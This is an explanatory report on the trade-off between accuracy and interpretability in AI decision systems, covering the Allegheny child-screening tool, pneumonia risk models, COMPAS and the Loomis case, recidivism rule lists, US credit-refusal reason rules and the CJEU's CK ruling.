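# Choosing less capable AI systems so that their decisions can be explained, challenged and defended

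## What it means to choose a less capable system

Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people can sometimes choose between a more accurate system whose answers nobody can explain and a less accurate one whose working anyone with the file can check. A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system and answers for what it does, may accept some extra mistakes so that it can explain and defend its decisions, and so that the person about whom it decides (the decision subject) can challenge them. Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices all face versions of this choice. So do companies that hand work to AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal.

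In February 2019, 36 members of the British public spent five days in citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, considering how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its explainability. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The jurors compared three imaginary systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert, but a person could fully trace its reasoning. The second was as accurate as the expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The third system was chosen by 31 of the 36 jurors for diagnosing strokes and by 33 for matching donated kidneys. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up.

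The same jurors voted very differently on criminal justice. The task was to decide who gets a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure, according to HERC, a health research centre that helped run the juries. Only eight jurors chose the unexplained system, and 15 chose the least accurate one. For screening job applicants, 20 chose the system in the middle.

The organisers had invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear-cut. Real choices are less so, and researchers dispute how often simpler systems are less accurate. The choice of witnesses may also account for some of the gap, because jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but on recruitment and criminal justice they heard from professionals who would use the system.

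### Four ways to accept less capability

The most familiar way to choose a less capable system is to use a simpler model. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation from inputs to output. It is a black box if the calculation is too complex to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania made a choice of this kind. Since August 2016, its staff have used a risk score when they decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues compared several kinds of model and chose a weighted sum of 126 items (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in a child's removal from home scored higher than one that did not. Guessing would give 50%. The weighted sum reached 75.97%, and a random forest, which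 combines hundreds of decision trees, reached 76.34%, a difference well inside the margin of error.

The gap looks larger for the high-risk flag, which the county cares about most. The weighted sum flagged 53.7% of the reports that ended in removal, and the forest flagged 56.6%. Per 1,000 reports, the percentages work out to about 13 more families flagged by the forest and six more removals caught. Both models' flags were right 47.6% of the time, so the county gave up very little by choosing the weighted sum. Its developers chose it for practical reasons, because a set of weights is easy to put into service and a forest of linked trees is hard to debug. They did not list helping families to challenge a score as a reason, although the county does release the weights on request.

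Allegheny limits its system in a second way, by giving it a narrower role and having a human decide. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as support for call screeners and their supervisors. Staff see a number and have full discretion for 72% of reports. The default for the 24% in the high-risk group is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons.

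In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) argue that putting a human in charge can make a decision harder to challenge, because the person affected now has to find out what the human did with the machine's recommendation. The human may have misused a good prediction or made up for a bad one. A deployer can also use the human's role to deflect blame. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes over AI systems. In one of them, the insurer UnitedHealth stressed that its algorithm only advised the people who made the decisions.

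A deployer can also lock the model, so that it gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately replaces it. A self-learning system, by contrast, changes its own rules or weights in use, without a person approving each change. Locking gives up whatever the system might have learned from new cases, but it lets a reviewer who opens a complaint six months later rerun the case on the model that decided it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) favours version numbers and change logs for much the same reason. Locked models do become outdated, though. Allegheny's records changed so much in the two years after launch that its developers had to drop public benefit records and most of the mental health fields from the second version.

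The newest option is a smaller general model, such as a modest language model used where a much stronger one is available. Unlike the other options, a small language model is still a black box, and nobody can follow its calculation line by line. But a deployer may be able to run it on its own machines, keep an exact copy, and afford to test it at length on the one job it has to do. Whether any of that helps a decision subject depends on whether the deployer shares the results.

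All four differ from removing dangerous skills, such as a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or pathogens. Developers who do this also make a system less capable on purpose, but their aim is to stop users from harming other people. It does not make it easier for someone to challenge the model's decision to refuse them a loan.

### Grounds for a challenge

In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. The bank might tell her to pay off a loan and apply again. This kind of advice, on what a person could change to get a different decision next time, is called recourse, and it assumes that the present decision is correct. But if the bank has an old figure on file and her debts are already low enough, she needs contestability, which is the ability to obtain grounds for challenging a decision and to have it reviewed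 by someone who can change it. The two sides cooperate in recourse, but when Aisha challenges a decision already made, the bank may have good reason not to want its mistake found.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the grounds of a challenge. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, which is easier for a layperson to meet. Aisha's recent loan statements would meet it. To overturn the refusal, somebody has to put the right figure into the formula and get a different answer.

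Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, aim for the higher standard and look for evidence that should reverse a decision by the deployer's own standards. They find three kinds. One is an error in the file, like the one about Aisha's debts, whose correction would change the result. Another is a relevant fact that the system never considers. For example, a student whom software accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay.

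The last is predictive multiplicity, where several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Suppose a bank could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about this applicant, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Unless the bank has some reason to think its own model is better than the rest, its refusal also has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

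An interpretable model helps with some of this evidence much more than the rest. It helps a lot when a fact is wrong, because Aisha could redo the sum herself. With a black box, she would need either permission to query the system with corrected figures or a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the output and which may not match the real calculation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations can show at most that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case. A simple model does little for the student with the drafts, who needs a person with the authority to read them. And if the bank showed every applicant the record it holds, as Huang and Grote suggest, most errors like Aisha's would come to light without any explanation of the model.

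A challenge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. The system may be opaque, or the person may get an explanation but be unable to verify it. There may be no forum to hear the person's evidence, or the forum may have no clear standard for success. Finally, the challenge may succeed but change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record. A simpler model can help with the first two failures. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues collected, institutions denied responsibility, claimed trade secrets, and delayed corrections for years. These disputes drew public attention, so they may be more bitter than the average complaint, but they show how little a right to challenge can achieve by itself.

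### Reasons and a second look

Abiri's argument that accuracy does not confer legitimacy is a reply to any deployer who says that the best thing it can do for people is to be right as often as possible. In this report, a decision is legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it, even when it goes against them. Abiri uses the word for something more measurable, a widespread belief among those subject to a power that its use is rightful. Legitimacy in one sense can exist without the other, since people sometimes accept what they should not. His account of what produces the belief is useful for understanding both kinds of legitimacy.

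He first demands reasons for a system's decisions. When people cannot tell why a system acted, he argues, even its correct decisions look arbitrary to them. He also demands an impartial review, with a channel that people can find and use, a reviewer they recognise as impartial, and a remedy that repairs the damage. The reviewer must be able to see the record, including material about the model where the reasoning depends on it. Silence from the institution should not count as a refusal.

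None of this strictly requires an interpretable model. Abiri accepts that a deployer may be unable to explain each output and allows substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system and short letters of reasons in plain language. The case for a simple model is then that it makes honest reasons easy to give. The jury results also suggest that the demand for reasons is not universal. In the stroke scenario, 25 of the 36 jurors thought it not very important, or not at all important, that the patient receive an explanation.

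### Errors left after challenge

Another argument for the less accurate system is that it may end up with fewer errors if challenges correct a larger share of them. The errors that matter to the people affected are those that remain after everyone has had the chance to object. Their number equals the initial errors times the share that challenges do not correct.

In an invented example, a black box makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. Few people can work out what to object to, so challenges correct only 20% of the errors, and 64 remain. A simpler system gets 100 of the same decisions wrong, but people can see where it erred, so challenges correct 50% of the errors. That leaves 50 errors, fewer than the black box, even though the simpler system made more at first.

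In general, let E₁ be the simpler system's initial errors and c₁ the share that challenges correct, and let E₂ and c₂ be the same quantities for the black box. The simpler system leaves fewer errors when

E₁ × (1 − c₁) < E₂ × (1 − c₂)

or, rearranged, when c₁ > 1 − (E₂ / E₁) × (1 − c₂). With the invented figures, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Challenges must correct more than 36% of the simpler system's errors before it comes out ahead.

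That is a lot to ask if few people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2024. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 9% of all refusals. The figures cover refusals with or without AI, and some reversals may have happened because missing paperwork arrived late, so we can't tell from them how many refusals were mistakes.

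Still, if people appealed only 11.5% of the simpler system's errors in the illustration, 88 or 89 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. That is more than the black box makes without any appeals. People with a strong case probably appeal more often, which would help, but a deployer justifying a less accurate system by this argument has to know its appeal rate.

Appeals also overturn some correct decisions, which the formula doesn't include. In the illustration, the simpler system ends up with 14 fewer errors than the black box. That advantage disappears if its reviewers wrongly reverse 14 of its 900 correct decisions (about 1.6%) and the black box's reviewers wrongly reverse none. Making decisions easier to challenge may well increase these wrongful reversals, because people who understand a system can also argue better against its correct decisions.

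People also don't appeal errors in their own favour. A borrower who gets a loan he will never repay does not complain to the bank. A parent whom the Allegheny tool wrongly ranks as low-risk has no reason to complain, and the child probably can't. If half of the simpler system's 100 errors were of this sort, challenges would have to correct all the others to bring the total down to 50.

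## What simpler models cost in accuracy: pneumonia and reoffending

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients with a high risk of dying and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky for real patients and chose a less accurate model instead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why and shows how much of the lost accuracy a newer kind of interpretable model can recover.

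The project scored its models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure that Allegheny County's developers also used. Here, AUC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, scored 0.77. On another dataset, the network led by only about 0.02.

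The researchers also trained a system that produced rules a doctor could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of the others. But the new model was meant to decide who needed to go to hospital. If it ranked patients with asthma as low-risk, it would send home people whose good results had depended on intensive care.

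The neural network had learned from the same kind of data, so it had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they didn't know of. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but anyone could see its negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

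On the first dataset, the model that doctors could check had an AUC 0.09 lower than the network's. That gap probably overstates what patients lost. The test records reflected the same hospitals' practice as the training records, so ranking asthmatics as safe raised a model's score. Correcting the asthma weight would, if anything, lower the AUC while making the model less dangerous. Nobody knows how much of the network's lead came from patterns like this.

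### How a doctor reads and edits one term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the dataset with the smaller gap, which covers 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalised additive model. Amsterdam later used the same type of model to check welfare applications. For a risk of death *p* and facts about the patient x₁ to xₙ, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

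The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone, and each *f* is a curve that the computer learns from the data for one fact. In logistic regression every curve must be a straight line, so if risk rises with age it must rise at the same rate from 20 to 30 as from 70 to 80. An additive model drops that restriction. An extended version adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. A doctor can read each term as a coloured map. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

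| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which puts the network's score at roughly 0.86. The additive model with pairs therefore recovered most of the difference. But the difference was small, and Caruana and colleagues report no test on the dataset where the network had led by 0.09.

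A doctor reads the age term from a graph with age on the horizontal axis and points on the vertical axis. Age subtracts about 0.27 points from the score of a patient under 50, adds nothing at around 70, and adds about 0.35 at 86. If one patient in ten dies on average, the baseline score is −2.2, so a patient of 86 whose other terms add up to zero has a score of −1.85, or a 14% risk of dying. A patient of 40 who is otherwise the same has a score of −2.47, or an 8% risk.

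Asthma has only two values, yes and no, and the graph for "yes" is below zero. A doctor can delete the term, so that asthma makes no difference to the score, or redraw it above zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on software for making such edits, takes the first option and calls it conservative, because asthmatics arguably should score higher than average. Hospitals rarely left such patients without intensive care, so the data can't show how much higher, and anyone who redraws the graph has to choose the number using medical judgement.

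The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured". For the same patients, *GAM Changer* (2021) reports a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 and a fall after 100, neither of which matches what doctors know. Two black-box models trained on these records had the same age pattern, but it was harder to detect.

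The method has limits with larger models. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model had more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will read them all. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk. This lets the patient and doctor dispute particular terms in an individual case, but it won't reliably reveal a bad term that affects only a few people.

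### Eric Loomis and the secret score

The pneumonia researchers gave up accuracy for a model they could check. Some American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, without good evidence that it is more accurate than a simple model. Defendants cannot check how COMPAS calculates their scores because its developer, Northpointe, treats the calculation as a trade secret.

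Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the report, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

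Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and the court reasoned that he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts showed the score was mistaken. But he could not work out whether correcting an answer would change his score, and he could not dispute the formula's weights.

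The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the calculation is secret and that nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. The trial judge had said that it would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

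These restrictions reduce the score's influence without making it easier to challenge. They may even make a challenge harder, as Huang and Grote would predict, because a judge can always answer that the other reasons were enough to justify the decision.

COMPAS is secret but may not be complicated. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the COMPAS documentation describes a model people could understand if Northpointe published it. If so, Wisconsin could have insisted on disclosure and had an interpretable model with no loss of accuracy.

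Rudin also worries about typing errors, because the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 items. If clerks get each item wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error. With three items, the figure is 3%. The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, since many of its items help to plan treatment and don't affect the risk score. But a defendant who finds an error can't tell whether that item affects the score.

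### Three rules and two factors

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, set out to discover whether a model that anyone could read would predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. Rudin was one of the group. They used records from Broward County, Florida, and looked for the list of if-then rules that minimised

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

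The constant λ is the price of an extra rule. If it is 0.01, the list gets longer only when the new rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm discards a partial list as soon as it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list so far. When it finishes, it can certify that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better score on the training data. This is one of the lists it produced, in which the first rule that fits decides the prediction:

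1. A man aged 18 to 20: predict an arrest within two years.
2. Anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict an arrest.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: predict an arrest.
4. Everyone else: predict no arrest.

Rule lists from this method were right about 66.5% of the time, against 66.0% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reached a similar result on the Broward data with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The formula was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

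Dressel and Farid also reported that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS. This finding drew most of the attention and criticism. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the volunteers saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right, which real judges don't. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with people, but it doesn't apply to the two-factor formula. Their other objection, which does apply to the formula, is that probation officers use risk tools to find problems they can address, such as drug use or unemployment, and a formula based on age and convictions doesn't help with that.

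Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Their logistic regression was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They also tried to predict arrests for violent crime, and only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, but so is a rule that predicts no violence from anyone, so a tie on this measure can mean very little. On records from two other states, adding ten facts about matters such as work, education and drug use hardly changed the regression's accuracy but improved its ranking of people by risk, so two factors aren't always enough. The model with the extra facts was still a logistic regression that a defendant could follow.

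A published rule list might not have lowered Loomis's score, because with 12 previous arrests he would probably have met the third rule. But he would have known that the prediction rested entirely on the length of his record, and he could have argued that the record was old or that the judge had already counted it. A 19-year-old man with no record would have an even clearer argument, because the first rule gives a woman with the same history the opposite prediction. In Loomis's case, the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender.

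### Why many good models make a simple one likely

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. As a result, equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 660 of 1,000 defendants could agree about everyone, but they would disagree about 680 defendants if they were never wrong about the same person.

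When several models are equally accurate, a deployer can pick the one that people can check and lose no accuracy on average. The choice still matters to individual defendants. If the three rules flag a defendant and the two-factor formula clears him, he has the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think should count against a decision. With an interpretable model, he can discover this element of luck by working out both answers himself, although the choice of model still affects his result.

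Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that where many models are equally good, some are likely to be simple. She starts from noise, meaning that two people with identical records may go on to do different things. Complicated models tend to fit accidents in noisy training data and then do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models. A larger share of those turn out to be about equally good.

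The rest of the argument treats each possible model as a point, with models that behave alike close together. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance δ, much as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. If the good models fill a large region, many separate balls of radius δ fit inside it, and each ball contains a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that there are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls that fit. The theory goes back to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019).

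Much depends on the assumption about δ, which may not hold for a particular problem. "Simple" in the mathematics can also mean a polynomial of lower degree, which a defendant might still be unable to follow. Even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to find.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy way to check whether searching for an accurate simple model is worthwhile, which is to run several quite different algorithms on the data. If they all score about the same, there are probably many good models, and a simple one may be among them. The five methods in the pneumonia table are within 0.015 of one another, which is encouraging. On the other pneumonia dataset, the gap of 0.09 between the neural network and logistic regression would have been a warning.

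Rudin would like the law to forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker alternative, which would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Even the weaker rule would have helped the Wisconsin court, which had no such figure.

### How often the simpler model loses

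*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a broader test in which researchers compared simple and black-box models on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of the datasets, a simple model could be used with no loss of accuracy.

The study's detailed results don't support that wording. The best black box scored higher than the best simple model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few. The 70% claim makes sense only if small losses in accuracy are ignored.

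However, the researchers set a strict limit for simple models of seven rules, branches or weights, on the theory that people can't keep more than about seven things in mind. Neither the pneumonia model, with 56 terms, nor Allegheny's sum of 126 items would qualify, although people can read and correct both. A looser limit would probably have narrowed the gaps. The gaps also tended to be smaller on noisier datasets, as Rudin's theory predicts.

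The few very large gaps matter more to a deployer than the average gap, because its own problem may have one. The only way to find out is to build both kinds of model and compare them. INSEAD Knowledge recommends starting with the simple model and keeping it unless the black box is clearly better.

Simple models are sometimes more accurate because people can use them to find errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in the records, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Benchmark tests don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed.

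### Is accuracy what matters?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to value proven accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies a patient's mood. They use both drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate black box because it can't be explained may be putting its preference for explanations ahead of its patients' health.

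The pneumonia network doesn't refute London's argument, because its AUC came from old records and nobody had proved its accuracy in a trial, as is done for drugs. Such a trial would have meant sending home the patients with low scores, including asthmatics, and counting the deaths. The readable rule exposed the danger without one. But doctors who read a model catch only the patterns that strike them as wrong, so it would take a trial to reveal a false pattern that sounds plausible.

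The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that patients benefit from what doctors do with a prediction, so the more accurate system may not produce better outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors alone are right in 80 of 100 cases. A black box is right in 90, but doctors follow it only half the time, so together they get 85 right. An interpretable model is right in 88, and doctors follow it nine times in ten, so together they get about 87 right, two more than with the black box. This assumes that doctors are equally good at spotting both systems' bad predictions. If doctors followed both systems equally often, the black box would lead to more correct decisions.

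### Images and language

All the tests so far used tables in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that images and language are different. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary, so a complicated model has little noise to overfit. Very large neural networks dominate image and language tasks, but she thinks they have achieved little on noisy tasks because the noise leaves no further patterns to learn.

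Being able to check a model would be just as valuable for images. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to the patient's condition. As in the asthma case, the model had learned a misleading pattern, but a doctor could not remove this one by deleting a term, because the network has no separate term for "portable".

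Some image networks classify a new picture by comparing it with earlier examples, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that these matched the accuracy of unrestricted networks. A doctor can see which earlier case the network scored as similar and disagree with the choice. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so nobody can work through the whole calculation as Loomis could have worked through three rules.

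Noise alone doesn't make a simple model possible, either. Predictions of whether a patient will be alive in five years are noisy even when they are based on a scan. But a short formula needs meaningful inputs, and single pixels mean nothing to a doctor. A person or another model must first turn the scan into measurements such as the size of a tumour. The patient can then check the formula's arithmetic but may have to take the measurements on trust.

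The argument from noise compares models that have the same information, so language models raise a further difficulty for it. A language model that reads a defendant's whole file may predict better than a simple model that uses a table of ages and convictions, because the file contains more information, just as the ten extra facts improved the ranking by Lin and colleagues' regression. Recent results in AI diagnosis also come from systems that work with much more than a table. A simple model may predict as well if people can pick out the useful facts in the file and record them as columns. Otherwise, choosing the simple model means giving up that information.

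## Refused credit and the duty to give reasons

Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had arrived at his score, but a bank that refuses an American a credit card must give reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, age and other grounds, and added the duty to give reasons. Under the Act, a lender must answer a completed application within 30 days, and anyone it refuses has a right to a statement of the specific reasons.

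Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act, limits what counts as a reason. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not just tell an applicant that she missed its qualifying score or failed its internal standards. It must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it scored, even if she doesn't understand why something like the age of her car counted against her. If software scores an application and an employee then reviews it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

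### Aisha's scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards to award points for each fact about an applicant, then added up the points and approved anyone who reached a pass mark. Suppose the bank that refused Aisha a mortgage used the invented scorecard below, with a pass mark of 155. Her file lists her debt payments as 45% of her income, but the true figure is 25%.

| Fact | Aisha's file | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
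|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 10 | 30 | 36 |
| Share of card limit in use | 60% | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Missed payments in two years | None | 55 | 42 | 43 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 20 | 33 | 33 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | | 120 | 157 | 175 |

Aisha is 35 points short, and the bank has to give reasons for the shortfall. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods and allows others that give similar results. The bank can compare her with applicants who only just passed, and she falls furthest below them on her debt payments (20 points) and the age of her oldest account (13). Or it can compare her with all applicants, and she falls furthest below them on her debt payments (26) and her card use (19).

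Regulation B sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If the bank gives two, the method it chooses determines whether it tells Aisha about her old account or her card. She can pay down a card, but can only wait for an account to age.

Neither letter has to include the 45% figure. With the correct figure, she would earn 50 points for her debt payments instead of 10, bringing her total to 160, and the bank would approve her. To prove this, she needs her record and the scorecard, but the duty to give reasons doesn't entitle her to either. The letter does at least tell her which fact to ask about.

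### Reasons from a complex model

Reasons are easy to extract from a scorecard because a fact earns the same points whatever the other facts are. In many machine-learning models, a fact's effect depends on the others. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 4% for someone with low debts and an old account, 5% if only the debts are high, 6% if only the account is new, and 20% if both are true. The bank refuses an applicant with high debts and a new account. High debts add 1 point to the risk if the account is old but 14 if it is new, so it is unclear how much of the applicant's 16-point rise is due to the debts.

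The debts raise the risk by one percentage point, from 4% to 5%, if we add them first, but by 14, from 6% to 20%, if we add them after the new account. One popular method, Shapley values, averages over every possible order, which gives 7.5 percentage points to the debts and 8.5 to the account. That is a sensible convention, but the model never calculates either number. With hundreds of facts, the software usually has to estimate the averages, and another reasonable method may rank the reasons differently. The scorecard also left the bank some choice of reasons, but the bank could settle an argument by showing how many points each fact scored.

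The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the circular's main point was that a lender must give precise reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them.

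The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with lenders who ticked the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form. Under the circular, a lender whose algorithm refused someone because of her profession could not tell her that her income was insufficient.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. But the circulars only gave the Bureau's reading of the law. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate reasons and make no exception for complex models.

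A revised Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender's policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Refused applicants still have the same right to reasons, but those who suspect discrimination can make less use of the reasons under Regulation B.

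### A contest to explain a black box

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a contest with Google and several universities on explaining credit models. Entrants received about 10,000 records of people who had applied to borrow against their homes. They had to train a black-box model to predict who would repay, and then explain how the model worked.

A team from Duke University that included Rudin ignored the second half of the task and submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. It sorted the facts about an applicant into small groups, calculated a score for each group and combined the scores. A lender could see which group had caused a refusal, and which facts within that group. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin reported in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that, on the contest's data, interpretable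 models differed in accuracy from the best black boxes by less than one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The Duke team did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award.

A lender choosing the Duke model would have made, at worst, fewer than ten extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and could have taken its reasons straight from the model. Rudin expects simple models to do well when outcomes are noisy, as loan repayment is. However, the data included a risk score calculated elsewhere, which an applicant would have had no way to check even after following all of the Duke model's arithmetic.

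### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK was unhappy because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to hand over.

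In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* that the agency must explain, concisely and in terms CK can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the agency must explain its algorithm but need not publish it. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did not provide for a similar review of COMPAS.

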